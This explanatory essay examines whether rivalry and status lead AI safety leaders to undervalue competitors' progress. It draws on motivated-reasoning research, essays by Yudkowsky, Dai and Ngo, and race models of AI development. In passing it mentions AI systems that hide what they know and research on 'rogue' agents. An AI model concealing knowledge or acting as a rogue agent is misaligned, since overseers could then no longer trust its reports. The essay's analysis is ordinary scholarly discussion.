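# Rivalry and motivated reasoning among the leaders of AI safety projects

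## Motivated reasoning, status and the organisations that work on AI safety

Leaders of AI safety research and policy projects share the goal of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, but they also compete for staff, money and credit. Some writers argue that this competition distorts leaders' judgement, and that someone who has staked a career on one approach will unknowingly undervalue other people's progress. Other writers think leaders have different reasons for their behaviour, or that the competition is healthy.

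Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Suppose the director of an alignment group has spent seven years trying to work out how to tell whether an AI system is hiding something it knows. She reads that another group has solved this problem, and within an hour she has found a flaw. The other group tested its detector only on systems it had trained to hide things, and she doubts that it would work on a system that had learned to hide things on its own. She tells her staff that the result is weaker than it looks.

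Finding the flaw quickly doesn't show that she is biased, because someone who has spent seven years on a problem knows where attempts at it usually fail and should spot the weakness faster than a newcomer would. Even if the flaw is real, she may have judged the paper unfairly by giving it too much weight, since nearly every paper has flaws. It is more useful to ask how she would have treated the paper if her own group had written it. Her reaction is sound if she would have looked for the same flaw and thought it just as serious, but biased if she would have called it a limitation for future work.

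The bias would be in how much weight the director gives the new evidence, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose one in twenty past claims to have solved this problem held up, so she starts with odds of 1 to 19 that this one will. Suppose also that the new evidence is four times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. The odds become 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. She should still doubt the paper, so her doubt is no sign of bias. But if she treats the evidence as only one and a half times as likely, because of who produced it, she ends up at about 7%. An onlooker could hardly tell the difference, since in both cases she says she is not convinced.

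### Motivated reasoning

Psychologists call the suspect version of her reaction motivated reasoning, in which a wish for a certain conclusion affects how a person seeks or weighs evidence, usually without the person noticing. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished two goals that people bring to a question. People with an accuracy goal use the methods that seem most appropriate for finding the right answer, while people with a directional goal use the methods most likely to yield the answer they want.

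People who want to reach a particular conclusion still cannot believe whatever they like. On Kunda's account, they try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they cannot, they accept the unwelcome conclusion. But what they want to believe affects which facts and rules of inference come to mind as they build the case. They do not notice what they failed to recall, so the case looks objective to them.

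Careful reading therefore does not prevent motivated reasoning. In one experiment that Kunda reviewed, people read a study whose conclusion about caffeine and disease was bad news for them. They could tell the method's strengths from its weaknesses, but they rated it as less sound than other readers did. In another, supporters and opponents of capital punishment each found more fault with the study that contradicted their view, and they raised reasonable objections about sample size and missing controls. If leaders in AI safety are biased in this way, they will probably mark rival work down on reasonable technical grounds rather than flatly deny that it has any merit.

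An old objection to experiments like these is that readers may have found the unwelcome study less plausible because of what they already believed, not because of what they wished were true. Kunda tried to rule this out with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the risk was serious. Men, who presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine, showed no such gap, so the women's wishes seem to have affected their judgement. Still, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, regard the problem as unsolved, because what people want to be true is so often what they already believe. They describe a 2024 experiment in which participants stated their beliefs and wishes separately and then rated the methods of a fictitious study, some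 without knowing its results. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to the bias, but they note that even here a belief may have grown out of a wish, or the other way round.

They also describe a dispute about what counts as bias. Some theorists hold that it is rational to inspect an unwelcome result more closely, since a well-informed person has reason to expect a mistake in it. Others reply that this is rational only if the person formed their earlier beliefs fairly, and that the quality of a study does not depend on whether the reader likes its conclusion. Hutmacher and colleagues doubt that experiments can decide between these standards. In the invented case, the director is entitled to her odds of 1 to 19 only if she kept an honest count of past failures, including her own.

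### Status and rivalry

The director mostly stands to lose status, meaning the respect and deference she receives from people whose opinion matters to her. In *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) distinguish status from power and financial success. They conclude from a review of the literature that people's self-esteem and even their physical health appear to depend on status.

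Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, distinguish two kinds of status: dominance, which rests on force or the threat of force, and prestige, which is deference that others give freely, typically to someone they hope to learn from. Threats can include withholding resources, so the head of an AI company, who controls jobs and computing power, may have some of both. The head of a small research group has little except prestige. A rival's breakthrough would seem to weaken that prestige, since people who want to learn about the problem can now learn from the rival.

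The most prestigious members of a group are not always the most knowledgeable. In *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, Brand and Mesoudi (2019) gave a general-knowledge quiz to 30 established groups in Cornwall, including sports clubs, bands and businesses. Members who influenced their group's answers were rated higher for both prestige and dominance, but neither rating predicted whom the group chose to play a bonus round for money. People tended to choose whoever had scored best alone, although they had not seen the scores. This is encouraging, but it may not generalise, because the quiz had right answers and the members had just spent ten minutes hearing one another argue for their answers.

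Rivalry is competition with a particular person or group whose success feels like one's own loss. In *The Psychology of Rivalry*, Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw (2010) distinguish it from ordinary competition by holding the objective stakes fixed. If a scientist would mind losing a prize to one colleague far more than to another, the difference is rivalry. It can be one-sided, and the other party may be unaware of it. Kilduff and colleagues argue that rivalry grows with similarity, proximity and a history of contests. They mention academics who watch certain colleagues' citation counts, but they tested the theory on American college basketball teams, so applying it to research directors is only a reasonable guess.

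These terms distinguish four things that are easy to confuse. The director may want to win. She may act to win, for instance by rushing out a paper, keeping her code private or hiring away the other group's best researcher. She may misjudge the rival work by rating the evidence for it lower than it deserves. And she may not know that she misjudges it.

None of these implies the others. Many ambitious people judge their competitors very well, and much of what people do to win makes sense only if they rate the rival highly. A director who disparages the paper in public but admires it in private is trying to win, and there is nothing wrong with her judgement. A director who knows she is always hard on that group, and so gives the paper to a colleague, is biased but aware of it.

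The narrow claim is that rivalry makes leaders of alignment projects judge others' progress less favourably than the evidence warrants, and that they don't notice they are doing so. Evidence that a leader is ambitious, secretive or aggressive in hiring is much easier to find, but it does not establish this claim.

### Alignment and the organisations that work on it

Modern AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human text and then from further training. Developers do not write out a system's goals, so they have to find out afterwards what it has learned. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026) describes alignment as the effort to steer advanced systems so that they reliably act as people intend, without unintended or harmful behaviour. Researchers disagree about how far this effort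 has succeeded. *No, alignment isn't solved*, published online by Transformer early in 2026, described one researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had left a safety job because he thought that current strategies would be enough. It also quoted Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, saying that the field was still working "on easy mode" because its models were not yet really superhuman. These disagreements stem from different research agendas, meaning a group's chosen approach and its assumptions about what makes the problem hard.

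The field has no standard type of organisation. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected papers from a list of 35 AI safety labs, including Anthropic, Meta, small charities, university centres and a British government institute.

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the most capable systems and employ safety teams to study them. Their researchers have computing power and access to models that outsiders lack. OpenAI made this point in February 2026 when it gave $7.5 million to outside alignment research, and added that independent teams could pursue ideas that fit no single company's plans (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*). But company researchers have less freedom to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers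 before release, and that comments from outside the research team were mostly about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right (*The perils of AI safety's insularity*).

Independent research groups, most of them non-profits, choose their own questions and depend on donors. They include Redwood Research, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. Outside evaluators test systems that other organisations have built. The best known, METR and Apollo Research, are small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Research and evaluation overlap. Redwood, which runs on a $36 million grant, also investigated what Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI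 IPOs*, calls OpenAI's "rogue agents".

That grant came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer, which also gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, names employees of AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation as other sources of funding, and suspects that wealthy donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, a main funder of Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn also have heavy financial exposure to AI. Governments fund this work too. The British institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million for about 60 projects, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, which is therefore helping to fund its own outside critics. OpenAI says that it has no influence on which projects are chosen.

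People move between all these organisations. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and by late 2025 was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Many of the field's researchers live in or near Berkeley and San Francisco, which are 13 miles apart. A leader who reads a rival's paper may well be reading the work of a former colleague who lives nearby. Kilduff and colleagues would expect rivalry in these conditions, but people also make friends and share results in them. Transformer's sources said people generally handled the tension between AI companies and safety researchers in good faith.

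### Why credit is scarce and quality hard to judge

Training places and grants have been scarce. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate was close to Harvard's, according to Transformer. Mowshowitz (2025), who advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he saw more good applications than the fund could support. Money may soon be easier to find. Stan reported in September 2026 that the next wave of funding would not arrive until AI companies listed on the stock market, and Anthropic had listed by late November.

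More money would not make credit plentiful in the same way. In an experiment with 226 participants, Anderson and Hildreth found that people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it (*Striving for superiority*). If research directors feel the same way, doubling a field's grants would not necessarily double the status its leaders want. In its call for proposals, *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving is now looking for founders to take on problems "that no one owns". A founder who accepts has fewer rivals for a while, but probably also has more to lose if someone else finds a better answer.

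The work is also hard to judge because the systems that worry alignment researchers most, those far more capable than people, do not exist yet, so no one can test methods on them. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood, told Transformer that once models are very superhuman, "lots of stuff starts breaking down". A method that works today may seem like a large step or nearly worthless, depending on what one expects of later systems. The director's complaint about the detector reflects this kind of disagreement, and both sides could argue about it for years in good faith.

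Peer review and funders are also weak checks on this work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers far too slow, so many researchers post their work online without waiting for review, often on the forum LessWrong. Mowshowitz writes that he could not seriously investigate every promising funding application and had to rely on rules of thumb.

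Hutmacher and colleagues report that motivated reasoning is most common where information is ambiguous, and that it probably grows as a belief becomes more central to a person's identity. Both conditions are strong in alignment research. This makes the narrow claim plausible but doesn't show that it is true, because ambiguity produces honest disagreement just as readily. Some motivated errors in the field also wouldn't support the claim. For example, Transformer quotes a group of researchers who warn that people worried about AI may read too much into signs of "rogue" behaviour. But the whole community shares the wish to find such behaviour, which would make its members too lenient towards one another's alarming results.

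Four views compete to explain how leaders treat one another's work, and a person could hold more than one of them.

- Rivalry distorts leaders' judgement, so that they discount progress by others that threatens their own standing and do not notice that they are doing it.
- The race to build advanced AI explains how leaders behave, because anyone who stops competing in order to help a rival risks losing to someone less careful, however accurately everyone judges everyone else.
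- Leaders reject rival work because they disagree about what makes alignment hard, and a result that solves the problem on one group's assumptions may barely touch it on another's.
- Competition for credit does more good than harm, since the effort, the scrutiny and the spread of approaches that it produces are worth more than the unfair verdicts that come with it.

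## The view that rivalry distorts leaders' judgement

The best-known arguments that status distorts judgement in AI safety come from people in the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and Richard Ngo all made them in online essays that drew partly on their own mistakes. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, and Ngo worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI.

None of these essays makes the narrow claim. They criticise people for misjudging their own plans and contain little about how anyone judges a competitor's results. The narrow claim seems to have no clear first statement in print, so anyone defending it has to build a case from arguments that Yudkowsky, Dai and Ngo made for broader purposes.

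### What Yudkowsky, Dai and Ngo argued

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky described realising in late 2002 that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have been a catastrophe if anyone had managed to build it. He had gone about six years without changing his mind, which he blamed partly on status. People trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities, got credit for having code, or at least for being ready to write some. Someone who admitted to not being ready looked no different from everyone else who couldn't build one. But he mainly blamed never having really felt that the future could go wrong.

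He suspected other AGI researchers of the same blindness. He thought they were scared by the idea of a headline announcing that someone else had got there first, but not in the same way by the thought of killing everyone through their own mistake. So when they told him that a project that slowed down for safety would lose to one that didn't, he thought they were mostly reacting to the prospect of losing, though he added that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, replied in the comments that anyone who solved safety before starting on AGI was unlikely to be first, which could be true whether or not anyone was afraid of being upstaged.

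Yudkowsky's essay is about the fear of a fast rival, which is awkward for the narrow claim because that claim requires leaders to be unfair about a rival's work on safety. A researcher who is terrified of being upstaged takes the rival's progress very seriously, perhaps too seriously. The two ideas are compatible only if leaders judge a rival's speed differently from its safety. A leader might hurry because they overestimate how close the other team is to a powerful system, and refuse to stand aside because they underestimate how safe that team has made it.

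MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was interested in building what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, meaning an AGI that would be safe and good for humanity. Some people there thought that a team should at least investigate whether this was feasible. In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, written by November 2012, Dai worried that such a team might not be rational enough to say no and give up. Its members might be overconfident, unwilling to write off years of theory, or too attached to their status and identity as Friendly AI researchers.

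One commenter thought that errors connected with status might be the worst. Another said it might be hard to find people who understood the problem deeply but wouldn't become attached to working on it. This remark is closer to the narrow claim than anything in Dai's post. The people best able to judge a new result are usually those who have worked longest on the same problem, and they also have the most to lose if someone else has solved it.

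Dai made a more general argument in *Managing risks while trying to do good*. Communities give people status for trying to do good long before anyone knows how their projects will turn out. Altruists who care about status will therefore want to be seen doing good as well as to do it. These aims conflict when a project might cause serious harm, because admitting the risk means admitting that the project does less good on average than it appears to. Dai expected such people to play down the risk when talking to others, and perhaps in their own thinking.

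Dai later applied the idea to people who might take up neglected problems such as the welfare of AI systems or AI's power to manipulate people. He warned that they could become a group whose identities, livelihoods and social status depended on having good solutions, and who would then resist concluding that the problems could not be solved without a long pause in AI development. But people in that position would have reason to judge their competitors' work too generously, since a competitor's success would also show that no pause was necessary. Dai has applied the same suspicion to himself, saying he may not have argued hard enough against some of Yudkowsky's assumptions because they made his own interest in decision theory look important.

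The most detailed accusation is in Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), which argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did a great deal to make AI more capable, though many of them thought this dangerous, and persuaded themselves they were doing it for safety. One of their arguments concerned "overhangs". If AI systems could improve suddenly once someone invested more in them, the jump might be dangerous, so it seemed better to use up the easy gains early. Ngo says that people defended speeding up whichever ingredient of progress they wanted to work on, and assumed that some other ingredient would keep the overall pace down. Meanwhile, others were finding reasons to speed up those other ingredients.

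*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* discusses an earlier post in which Ngo called a related habit "jumping down the slippery slope". People who do this decide that an outcome is inevitable and that their own contribution hardly matters, and they end up contributing a lot to it.

He also points to an inconsistency. Some researchers defended work on language models by saying that these were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. But alignment researchers at all three companies then trained language models further with reinforcement learning, using people's ratings of their answers as the reward. Ngo thinks this is significant evidence that the argument was insincere. It is better evidence than a guess about somebody's feelings, but it isn't conclusive, because a person could honestly believe that adding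 a little reinforcement learning to a language model is much safer than training a system entirely that way.

Ngo also criticises himself, saying that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. While writing the essay, he found that he had once strongly downvoted a post about the field's reluctance to challenge AI companies, and he thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI. This is the closest example in these sources to the narrow claim, because a motive he now regrets affected his judgement of someone else's work. But he feared offending a powerful ally, and the post's author was not his rival.

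### How the distortion would work

The case of the director who found a flaw in another group's detector within an hour can illustrate how these arguments might together support the narrow claim.

First, the other group's success threatens her standing, especially if it suggests that she spent seven years on the wrong approach. But if they built the detector on her early papers, their success would make her look better, and she would have no motive to doubt it. People who hold this view should therefore expect leaders to be unfair to some competitors and generous to others.

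Second, the threat raises the director's standard of proof. She asks whether the evidence allows her to believe a result she likes, but whether it forces her to believe one that threatens her, and she can do this without telling herself anything false.

Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases before moving to alignment research in 2022, argues in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* that experiments tend to understate the effect of bias, because small biases enter at several stages of thinking and compound.

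In the earlier made-up example, the evidence multiplied a fair reader's odds by four and the biased director's by only one and a half. Several smaller errors could produce that difference. Suppose the director reduces the multiplier by 28% when she chooses whom to ask about the paper, by another 28% when she reads it, and by another 28% when she remembers it a month later. Together, these errors reduce the multiplier from four to about one and a half.

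The director may well treat the next paper the same way. Suppose three independent results come out, each as strong as the first. The fair reader's odds that the method works rise from 1:19 to 64:19, a probability of 77%. The director's rise only to about 3.4:19, or 15%, so she still thinks it probably doesn't work.

Third, she can use arguments about distant consequences to justify whichever verdict she prefers. She can say that the detector will fail on systems much more capable than today's, or that it will do harm by making companies confident enough to release dangerous systems. If her own group had built it, she could say that an imperfect detector is better than none and that it gives researchers time to develop something better. All of these arguments are reasonable. Ngo argues that the future could go in so many ways that people can concentrate on the possibilities that suit them.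 The director could not keep doing this for long in a field with quick, decisive tests.

Fourth, the people around her don't object. Her staff are the most likely to notice that she forgave the same flaw in their own paper last month, but they depend on her for jobs and references and have staked their careers on her approach. Ngo describes something similar across the whole field. He says people were extremely afraid of criticising the powerful in public and had strong norms of assuming good faith, so the community never established who was reasoning honestly. The other group would certainly object, but the director can attribute its objections to rivalry.

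Ngo's testimony supports the third and fourth steps, although he was writing about people who justified their own projects. The first two depend on general psychology, particularly on whether experiments show that a threat to someone's standing changes their judgement.

### Why the self-deception might last

A leader who keeps underrating competitors should be harmed by it, for example by spending years on a problem that someone else has already solved, so it is not obvious why the habit would survive. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more successfully. Liars have to keep track of both the truth and the lie, and they may give themselves away by looking nervous or by trying too hard not to. People who believe what they are saying have neither problem. If others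 discover the falsehood, they are also likely to punish an honest mistake less severely than a lie.

On this theory, a director who has convinced herself that the detector is weak will probably be more persuasive to a funder than one who says so but privately admires it, because she does not have to hide her opinion. The more biased director may therefore raise more money and recruit better people, at least until someone can test who is right. That may take ten years in research, whereas a basketball coach who underrates an opponent may find out within days.

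This explains how leaders could benefit from deceiving themselves, but it doesn't show that any particular leader does so. The benefit also depends on listeners taking sincerity as a sign of truth. A funder who assumes that all directors sincerely underrate their competitors will discount what they say about one another.

Part of the pattern has a less sinister explanation. People who think another group's approach is better tend to join that group, and people who lose faith in their own approach stop leading it. The leaders who remain will mostly be people who think little of the alternatives, even if they all formed that opinion honestly. Leaders' preference for their own research agendas is therefore not enough to show that rivalry is at work.

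### Whether "status" can explain anything it likes

The whole argument depends on status, and critics complain that the word is too loose to explain anything. Dai met this objection in December 2023, in the comments on Chappell's *Doing Good Effectively is Unusual* (2023), a defence of effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. After Dai suggested that effective altruists should take status more seriously, a commenter called JWS replied that writers on LessWrong use it as a magic word that can explain anything, that they never define it clearly, and that one of the works they cite most is a book about improvised acting. JWS also thought that the theory was dangerously close to being unfalsifiable, because talking about status counts as evidence of its importance, while not talking about it is treated as self-deception and so counts as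 evidence too.

Dai agreed that the subject was not very scientific or well studied, and mentioned two popular books. He said he believed in status because some behaviour was hard to explain without it, such as communities adopting extreme beliefs for no apparent reason. Another commenter, titotal, said that a shocking event can radicalise a group, or that moderates can leave, which makes the average member more radical and drives out more moderates. titotal thought status played a fairly small part. When a third commenter, prisonpent, attacked Dai's claim that humans have morality in order to win status games, Dai conceded that it was too strong or oversimplified.

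JWS had the stronger argument in this exchange, at least about Dai's general theory. The narrow claim is less vulnerable because it can rely on psychologists' definition and measurements of status. It is also testable, because evidence that leaders judge threatening and unthreatening work by the same standard would refute it.

But this is only so if the view's supporters say in advance whose success threatens whom. Otherwise they can explain any verdict after the event. If the director dismisses the detector, they can say she is protecting her status, and if she praises it, they can say she is gaining status by looking generous. They can explain Ngo's views the same way, since he may gain standing by exposing the failings of well-known researchers. One reader pointed out to him that people paid attention to his writing partly because he had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Such remarks are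 no reason to think Ngo is wrong, and they prove just as little about anyone else.

It is also easy to misjudge particular people's motives, even for someone who was there. Ngo originally wrote that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had been unwilling to hold back a paper that sped up AI development. He retracted this after seeing further evidence. He also accepts that it is hard to know exactly why any given person endorsed a given argument.

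### Whether fear of extinction would cancel out rivalry

Many people in AI safety think that advanced AI could kill everyone, including them. If they are right, a competitor's solution might save their lives, so it seems odd to think they would look for reasons to reject it. A doctor with cancer would presumably welcome a cure from a rival hospital.

Two of Ngo's readers argued about something similar. John said that he could very likely earn ten times as much by working to make AI more capable, but that he cared far more about not dying. Jan belonged to a group that noticed some promising ways to make AI more capable in 2023, decided not to write about them, and then had trouble raising money and keeping people. Jan replied that hardly anyone consciously agrees to help kill everyone for money. Instead, people's beliefs shift until the rewarding course looks harmless or even helpful, and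 intelligent people just find cleverer justifications. John accepted that this was true of most people, but thought he had learned to notice and distrust the pull of status. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* also treats intelligence as a poor safeguard, and lists competition among the things that drive brilliant people to do idiotic things.

Jan's reply works well for the narrow claim. Once the director finds the detector unconvincing, she believes she loses nothing by rejecting it, so she never has to choose between her reputation and her life.

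Another reply, suggested by Yudkowsky's essay, is that people feel the threat of being upstaged far more vividly than the threat of extinction. This was probably true of many AGI researchers in 2008, but it is less convincing for people who have since spent their careers thinking about extinction.

*Who aligns the alignment researchers* replies that people do not value their own survival above everything else. Economists infer from what people will pay for small reductions in risk that an average person values a life at about $5 million to $8 million. At that rate, cutting the director's own risk of death by one percentage point would be worth $50,000 to $80,000 to her, and she might well value her reputation more. But the essay also notes that people care about other people's lives, which could raise the figure a great deal. It ought to be enormously higher for someone who went into the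 field to save the human race, so the reply is weak for the leaders it is meant to describe.

None of these replies deals with the possibility that fear of extinction biases people in the opposite direction. Someone who badly wants the problem solved may be too quick to believe that anybody has solved it. The director would then have one wish that made her too hard on the detector and another that made her too easy on it. If the second wish were stronger, she would overrate the detector, and the narrow claim would be false in her case, even if she overrated her own group's work still more. Arguments about incentives can't settle which wish is stronger.

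Hope would also affect some leaders less than others. A person well known for saying that alignment is nearly hopeless would lose standing if anyone solved it.

### What the view predicts

Leaders who hold back only because they are in a race could still judge rival work accurately in private. A company head might refuse to help a competitor while telling the board that the competitor's safety method is excellent. But if rivalry has distorted the leader's judgement, the leader should be as harsh in private as in public, because the leader believes the criticism.

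If leaders reject rival work because they disagree about what makes alignment hard, it shouldn't matter who did the work. The director should be just as sceptical of the detector if it came from a retired professor or a student in her own group. On the rivalry view, she would be less sceptical in both cases. She would also become less sceptical if the threat went away without any new evidence, for instance if the other group's leader left the field or offered her a share of the credit.

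The two explanations differ most in what they predict about close competitors. If leaders reject work because of its assumptions, they should be hardest on groups with different assumptions and welcome results from groups that see the problem as they do. Kilduff and colleagues argue that rivalry is strongest between similar people, and groups with the same assumptions compete most directly for the same credit. So if rivalry distorts leaders' judgement, they should be most unfair to the people they agree with. Harsh criticism alone would not show this, because such people also know best where one another's methods are likely to fail. A better test would compare how leaders treat a rival's work with how they treat equally close work by someone who is no threat to them.

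The view that competition for credit does more good than harm is harder to separate from this one, because its supporters can accept that leaders are biased. They only have to believe that other people's scrutiny corrects leaders' unfair judgements before those judgements do much damage.

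## The view that the race, and not bias, explains how leaders behave

On the race view, a company head who praises a competitor's safety method to her board but refuses to help that competitor is showing sound judgement, because a third company that takes fewer precautions could overtake them both. The view holds that a leader with no vanity would do the same, though to an outsider the company head may look like someone who can't bear to let a rival win.

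### What leaders say about slowing down

Heads of AI companies often describe their own position in these terms. Early in 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that rules for AI had to be international because nations would otherwise compete, as Axios reported in *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). Asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one, he said "I think so". He added that a pause by one company, or even by the whole West, would not help unless the rest of the world accepted at least some minimum standards. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that he would also prefer a slowdown, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

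Amodei went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to give evaluators this access regardless of what other companies did. But evaluators only check what a company is doing, and the steps that would slow AI down all need others to cooperate. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the industry had to put egos and competition aside to deal with the risks (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

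These statements fit the race view, but the leaders risked little by making them. *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, in the newsletter Nonzero, remarked that Hassabis's answer was easy to give because nobody expected all his competitors to agree. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A slowdown that applied to everyone would help keep Anthropic in front.

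Leaders who want to slow down but can't do it alone should also welcome laws that bind everyone. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. This counts against the idea that only the race keeps leaders from slowing down. But it is weak evidence of rivalry, since a company might oppose audits simply to save money and trouble.

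Leaders' admissions about their own companies give the race view stronger support. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Leaders who had convinced themselves that their own projects were safe would be unlikely to say such things in public, though those who do say them could still be unfair to competitors.

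Companies sometimes slow down alone, though not by much. In November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic would delay training a new model by at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial in a race" where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*). Anthropic and OpenAI also have safety policies under which their caution depends partly on their competitors. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models, which now applies only while the company believes it has a "significant lead" (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*). In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (80,000 Hours, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*).

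### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how careful the teams in such a race would be if nobody made any mistakes. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. This AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

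A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it, so the disaster hits every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse a team rates a rival's safe success than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

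Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that one leads by Δ. If the leading team chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. This gives the trailing team a chance of about s − Δ of a success worth 1. If it lets the leading team win, it has a chance s of an outcome worth 1 − e. It is indifferent between the two when

s − Δ = (1 − e)s

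which simplifies to s = Δ/e. If the leading team were any more careful than this, the trailing team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. The leading team's safety is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1, which matches the result in the paper.

Suppose the leading team has a lead of 0.2, and the trailing team has good reason to worry about what the leading team would do with a working powerful AI, which gives an enmity of 0.2. Then Δ/e is 1, so the leading team can take full precautions, and the trailing team's expected utility is 0.8 whether it overtakes or not. Now suppose the head of the trailing team would also hate to lose to this particular competitor, and her pride adds 0.3 to the enmity. The leading team's safety falls to 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 60%.

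Everyone in this example has accurate beliefs. The head of the trailing team knows the other team's capability and precautions, but she minds losing more than she did before. Status could therefore make the race far more dangerous even if the narrow claim is wrong.

The leading team's pride makes no difference here. Whenever the trailing team threatens to overtake, the leading team does better by trimming its precautions a little than by letting a less careful team win. It keeps making these small cuts until its safety falls to 0.4. If the leading team could bind itself to keep full precautions whatever happened, the trailing team would win with safety of just under 0.8, and a good outcome would be about twice as likely as when both teams compete.

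A longer lead has the opposite effect to enmity. With a lead of 0.5, the leading team could take full precautions even against the proud rival. Amodei reasons similarly about countries. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he accepts that the American lead over China limits how far companies in democratic countries can slow down. He also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*), which would protect that lead.

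Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what they know about one another. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |

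Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team in a crowded field will probably lose, so it gives up less by making its own AI riskier. The exception is when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can lead teams to take more risks. Teams that know nothing can't tell that they are in a close race, or that they are too weak to win without taking risks. But this result may depend on the model's simplicity, since each team chooses its precautions once and can't respond to what the others do later.

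### Whether racing is the sensible choice

The race explains what leaders do only if an unbiased person would also choose to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if the winner gains a large enough advantage, the fear of coming second outweighs the value of waiting, and rational competitors race however large the shared catastrophe might be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that racing is in a competitor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race and partly because the benefits of winning may be smaller than they seem.

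Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a conclusion between these two. In their model, two firms that care only about profit can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer in their interest, and they can keep to a slower pace without government enforcement. For risks in between, either racing or restraint can sustain itself.

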